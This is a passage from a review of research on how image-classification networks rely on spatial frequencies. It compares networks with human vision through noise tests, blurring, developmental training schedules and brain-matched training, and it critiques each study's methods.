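Most of the gain seems to come from removing the first diagonal, which contains only frequency zero, the image's average level in each colour channel. On ground surfaces, removing this diagonal raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 69.0% to 76.0%, averaged over six training settings, and removing three more added only 0.7 points. On tissue, a small vision transformer gained 3.6 points from removing the first diagonal and at most 0.6 from removing the next seven. The shortcut in these two fields is therefore largely overall brightness and colour, which vary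 with lighting and cameras. Subtracting each image's average colour would remove it.

Fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, reduced accuracy by as much as 70% in these fields, and training without low frequencies recovered up to 40%. The method also improved results by up to 8% when networks had to recognise everyday objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. However, it made both vision transformers less accurate on fabrics, where the photographs show people wearing the garments and include strong background cues.

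Şirin and colleagues also tested large pretrained networks by fitting a simple classifier to their outputs. On images of ground surfaces, removing low frequencies raised the accuracy of DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, by up to 1.5%, but sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy. They infer that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. But CLIP's weights stayed fixed and its training data probably included few images filtered like this, so part of the drop may be due to the images being unfamiliar. DINOv2's gain is more convincing because DINOv2 had the same disadvantage.

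## 2023–2026: comparisons with human vision and attempts to match it

Perturbations that make a classifier fail completely hardly affect people. Several groups therefore compared the spatial frequencies that people and networks use, and tested whether a network becomes more robust when training or filtering brings it closer to human vision.

### The band that people use

Subramanian and colleagues borrowed a method from research on hearing, in which the experimenter adds noise to one band at a time and finds how strong it must be before recognition fails. They gave 14 people and 76 networks the same greyscale photographs from 16 everyday classes. They cut the contrast to a fifth so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. The noise had the same variance in every octave, as an ideal 1/f² image does, so it did not favour any band in advance. For each octave, they found the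 noise level at which accuracy fell to 50% and converted it into a sensitivity score. They then fitted a bell curve to the scores:

$$s(f)=A\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log_2 f-\log_2 f_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \text{width}=2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}\ \text{octaves}$$

The curve for people was centred on 40 cycles per image and was 1.0 octave wide, roughly what earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns. The networks' curves were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide. Coarse noise and very fine noise therefore disrupted the networks at strengths that people could ignore.

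The bandwidth figure for people is only approximate. A curve with that centre and width is at half its height at 28 and 56 cycles and near zero in the other five bands, so the figure depends on two measurements. The noise bands were also an octave wide, so the test could hardly have detected a narrower bandwidth. Fitting each person separately gave an average of 1.43 octaves, give or take 0.54, which is still well below the bandwidth of the narrowest network.

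Networks with narrower frequency bands classified images by shape more often on the cue-conflict test. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. People had the narrowest band and the highest shape bias, which fits the trend.

The relationship between bandwidth and robustness depended on the kind of network. Among versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, stronger training made the networks more accurate under attack but widened their bands, moving them further from people's. The three properties of the curve explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack among these versions. Among the other networks, narrower bands went with more robustness, but most of these networks did badly under attack.

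The 66% figure comes from a very large l∞ bound of 0.1, about 25 brightness levels out of 255. The correlation disappeared with the more usual bound of 4/255. The group attributes this to even lightly trained networks resisting the weaker attack. The paper is also inconsistent about which networks it tested. Its appendix lists the three most strongly trained versions among those that scored below 50% without any noise, which would make the test impossible. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust, but they leave testing whether the relationship is causal to later experiments.

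### Adding noise and removing content

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) reported in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that robust networks rely more on coarse content than on fine content. They tested networks on hybrid images, like those that Lin and colleagues had used for training, and varied the cutoff between the coarse and the fine content. As the cutoff rises, a network's answer changes from the class of the fine content to the class of the coarse content. A network whose answer changes at a low cutoff needs only a little coarse content to classify the image by that content.

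On CIFAR-10, seven adversarially trained networks and two trained to resist image damage all switched at lower cutoffs than ordinary networks. Adding a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network also made it more robust. The pattern was less consistent on ImageNet, where two adversarially trained networks switched at lower cutoffs than the ordinary network but did worse on damaged images, probably because they were less accurate to begin with. On both datasets, too much or too little blur reduced accuracy on damaged images.

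Subramanian and colleagues consider a preference for low frequencies compatible with a band that widens, despite the apparent conflict, and note that adding noise and removing content also give different results in people. They don't say why, but the two-cue classifier from the linear theory suggests a reason. Removing either cue lowers its accuracy from 92.1% to 84.1%, so the cues are equally important by this test. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the fine cue lowers accuracy to 79.3%, while adding the same noise to the coarse cue has practically no effect, so only the fine cue matters by this test. The noise affects the cues differently because the fine cue has a hundred times the weight.

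Removing a cue tests whether the classifier can work without it, while adding noise tests whether the classifier can ignore the cue when it is misleading. In this example, adding noise to the fine cue hurts performance more than removing it, because the classifier keeps using the noisy cue.

People also give different results in the two tests. Coarse noise barely affected them, but *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* (2021) found that they recognised heavily blurred images fairly well. They can evidently use coarse content when nothing else is available and disregard it when it is corrupted. A network that relies on coarse content may be unable to disregard it. Adversarial training could then make the network more dependent on low frequencies and more vulnerable to noise there, which would widen its band. This agrees with the heat maps of Yin and colleagues,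 in which adversarial training slightly increased the errors caused by the lowest-frequency waves.

### Whether adversarial perturbations sway people

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether people are immune to adversarial perturbations. In one experiment, people had unlimited time to compare two copies of a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck. One copy carried a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other one that pushed them towards "truck". In some blocks people chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the sharper or less damaged copy would score 50% over the two questions.

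When no pixel value changed by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255 (the l∞ bound), people chose the copy that the networks favoured on 52% of trials, which was reliably above 50% with nearly 400 participants. A network not used to make the perturbations chose the favoured copy on 85.3% of trials. The effect on people grew as the bound rose to 16 levels, but they still made few errors when asked to identify single images.

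*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) had argued that people agree with networks mainly by making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. In its experiments, agreement fell to near chance when the choice of images and possible answers was controlled. The paired questions address part of this objection, although 52% is also near chance.

The result slightly weakens the idea that fragile features are invisible to people. It fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that many perturbations contain real information about the class, which people also register but weigh far less. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations from a transformer convinced people more than those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of the photograph more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly, at 0.16, with the difference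 in edge strength. The group did not report the perturbations' spatial frequencies. In their first experiment, which used brief exposures and a bound of 32 levels, they blurred the networks' input to imitate the retina. The blur would have discouraged very fine perturbations, so that experiment may overstate people's response to ordinary ones.

### Blurring the test images

Another way to compare people with networks is to check whether they fail on the same images. Error consistency measures this with Cohen's kappa:

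$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}},\qquad p_{\text{chance}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies of the two observers, and $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. A κ of zero means the observers agree as often as expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.375.

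Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text, held the previous record of 0.31 on a benchmark of 17 sets of altered images. Its shape bias was 0.99. Some researchers had suggested that learning to generate images, or the noise used in that training, made its behaviour human-like. If so, the human visual system might also work by generating what it expects to see.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-pass filtering improves behavioral alignment of vision models*, noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes everything finer than 32 cycles per image. So they blurred or shrank the test images for a large CLIP model without changing its weights. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 17 sets.

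| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

A model with no generative training can therefore make errors that are more human-like than Imagen's when it receives similarly coarse images. This removes the main evidence that generative training is necessary. Such training may still have an effect, because nobody ran Imagen on full-resolution images, and Imagen's shape bias is still higher than CLIP's when CLIP's images are shrunk in the same way.

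Wolff and colleagues point out that two observers can be fully consistent only if they are equally accurate, and the best blur lowered CLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level. But the original difference in accuracy was too small to explain the unblurred model's κ of 0.28 by itself, since overall accuracies of 78% and 72% still allow a κ of up to 0.84. The learned filter's score of 0.38 is an upper bound, because the group fitted its 12,544 parameters to the same images they used for the evaluation. The filter's shape is more informative than its score, because it kept mainly low frequencies even though nothing required it to.

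The group explains the improvement with human contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the faintest contrast a person can detect at each spatial frequency. People in the benchmark saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and short exposures shift sensitivity towards low frequencies. The best blur, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, roughly matches the sensitivity curve for that exposure. Using the curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365.

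This blur halves the amplitude of waves at about 17 cycles per image and leaves 2% at 40 cycles, the centre of the band that people used in the noise test. So the two studies seem to disagree about which frequencies people need. Exposure time may explain the disagreement, because Subramanian and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked, but neither group tested this by varying the exposure time.

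The sensitivity curve is also an imperfect model of what people see. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out that it describes only the faintest visible patterns. Well above that limit, patterns of equal contrast look equally strong at every frequency, but blurring weakens fine patterns whether they are strong or faint. They tested 45 image models on simple patterns and found that none followed the human curve, though a few were also most sensitive to middle frequencies. DINOv2 came closest to people overall. OpenCLIP, the family that includes Wolff and colleagues' model, responded very unevenly across frequencies. This makes it harder to argue, as Wolff and colleagues do, that blurring corrects a network whose sensitivity already resembles a person's at long exposures.

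### Training that starts with poor vision

Babies see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. Some researchers suspect that this early limitation helps people learn to recognise whole shapes, and several groups have imitated it by training networks on blurred images first.

Starting training with blurred images may have no lasting effect. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* found that a network trained on gradually sharper images ended up no better at recognising the most blurred ones than a network trained only on sharp images. The linear theory would predict this, because when the training data have a single best solution, their order affects how the classifier reaches that solution but not the final result. Training on a mixture throughout worked much better, and that network beat people by about 10%. In 2023, *Does training with blurred images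 bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reported that mixing blurred and sharp images widened the range of frequencies from which a network could recognise objects. A wider range makes the network more flexible, but it differs from the narrow band that people use.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, got a lasting effect with a fuller imitation of development. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and let the training images mature on the same schedule, with each pass through the data representing one to four months. Blur decreased, colour increased, and a contrast threshold fell. The threshold works on the Fourier transform of each image. It deletes every wave whose power is below a limit:

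$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here t is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the image's strongest wave, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, scaled from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the threshold's starting value and how fast it falls. The weak waves in a photograph are mostly fine, so the threshold acts partly as a low-pass filter. Unlike a blur, however, it can keep a strong fine wave while removing a weak coarse one.

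On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, ordinary training gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the new schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version reached 0.83 but lost about 4 points of accuracy, and the version designed to favour shape reached 0.90. When the group trained networks with only some of the three changes, blur alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to only 0.41, while contrast alone raised it to 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three together. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, but the difference between blur and contrast is large.

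When Lu and colleagues used the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order, shape bias was lower through most of training. The linear theory does not easily explain this effect of order, so the early images may have led the network to learn different features, which it then kept. But in the version with the highest shape bias, each pass through the data represented one month of development, so the images kept getting sharper until the last of 300 passes. Part of that network's shape bias may come from having had little time to learn from fully sharp images.

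Another test suggests that these networks learned more than how to do well on cue-conflict images. It uses scenes arranged to form an overall shape, such as a cat made of buildings. The network designed to favour shape identified the shape in 36% of images, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on images with replaced textures.

The evidence for adversarial robustness is much weaker. Accuracy under a strong iterative attack rose from 11% to 39%, but the attack's l∞ bound was 0.001, about a thirtieth of the 8/255 usually used on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks resisted such attacks better than networks trained with the new schedule, but handled random noise and most other damage less well. A few months later, *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applied similar limits on colour and sharpness to networks that learned from videos without labels,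 and also found better resistance to image damage.

### Networks trained to match brain activity

Networks can also be trained on brain recordings. Li and colleagues studied one network trained to respond to images much as a mouse's primary visual cortex does, and another that also had to predict a monkey's responses. Training on the mouse data raised the average perturbation needed to fool the network from 1.34 to 3.09 brightness levels and lowered its hybrid switching point from about 8.4 to 5.9 cycles per image. The monkey data gave smaller changes in both. This fits the animals' eyesight, since cells in the mouse's primary visual cortex prefer about 2.7 cycles per image at the image size used in the recordings, and the monkey's prefer about 16.

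The similarity also appears in networks that were not trained on brain data. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that units in robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer to those preferred by cells in the macaque's primary visual cortex than units in less robust networks do.

These are correlations, so a network that imitates a brain might be robust because it uses the same spatial frequencies as the brain, or some other change might cause both its robustness and its use of those frequencies. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to separate these possibilities in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*.

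One study began with seven 18-layer ResNets that classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. During training, each network also had to match human brain scans from one area of the visual system, ranging from the primary visual cortex to higher areas that respond to whole objects. Networks that matched higher areas were more robust. Control networks that matched random noise, or scans belonging to the wrong images, did not show the same improvement.

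To see which frequencies each network was sensitive to, the group attacked it and measured the share of the successful perturbations' power in each octave. They compared these shares with those for an ordinary network, then correlated the differences with the gain in robustness across the seven networks and three controls.

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
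| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

With ten networks, the 0.98 means only that the two rankings were almost identical. The shares also add up to 100%, so a larger share in one band means a smaller share elsewhere. A perturbation spectrum shows where a network is easiest to attack, which is a different measure from the noise test used to define the human band.

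Next, the group pushed new networks towards chosen bands without using any brain data. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only the chosen band was intact. Instead of deleting the other waves, they kept their strengths and scrambled their phases:

$$\phi'=\angle\big(M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

Here φ is the original phase of a wave, $\phi_r$ is a random phase, and M falls from 1 inside the chosen band to 0 outside it. The altered image keeps the original power spectrum, but only the chosen band still shows where things are. The group trained five networks for each condition and tested them on unaltered images.

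Networks pushed towards the human band were less robust than ordinarily trained ones, and a stronger push made them worse. Pushing networks towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or raised it modestly, depending on the version. Some of the low-frequency versions also kept part of the human band, but this cannot explain their gains, because the human band was harmful by itself. Networks pushed towards both bands at once had a spectrum more like that of the brain-matched networks, but they were still less robust than ordinary ones.

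Pushing the networks toward low frequencies shifted their perturbation spectra much further than brain matching had, but improved robustness less. If the shift in frequency were the main cause of robustness, the larger shift should have produced the larger gain. The push also made the way the networks grouped images little or no more similar to the brain scans. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations. They suspect that robustness comes from how those representations are arranged, with images of the same class close together and easy to separate from other classes.

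The harm from the human band fits the linear theory, in which weaker waves need larger weights and are easier to disturb. In an ideal 1/f² image, a typical wave between 28 and 56 cycles has a sixteenth of the amplitude of one between 1.75 and 3.5. On this view, a network that concentrates on the human band gives up the part of the image that is hardest to disturb. People presumably avoid the problem in some way that networks do not learn from training on scrambled images.

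In a further test, the group scrambled only the human band in the training images, and robustness fell. It fell further when they scrambled only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles, so the human band is useful but no more necessary than these coarsest frequencies.

The centre frequency of the mask that Shao and colleagues use for the human band needs checking. They set it to 4.5 octaves, the value that Subramanian and colleagues had fitted. That value is measured from 1.75 cycles per image, which puts the centre at 40 cycles per image, but the formula printed by Shao and colleagues measures from 1 cycle, which puts it at 23. This may be only a notation error, since the perturbation spectra did shift towards the intended band.

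Shifting a network's frequency profile by altering its training images was not enough to reproduce the benefit of brain matching. The experiments did not test whether brain matching would still work without the shift, which would require training a network on the brain scans while holding its frequency profile fixed. The group also notes that its method biases a whole network at once, whereas cells in the visual cortex prefer many different frequencies even within one small region, so building such variety into a network might have a different effect.
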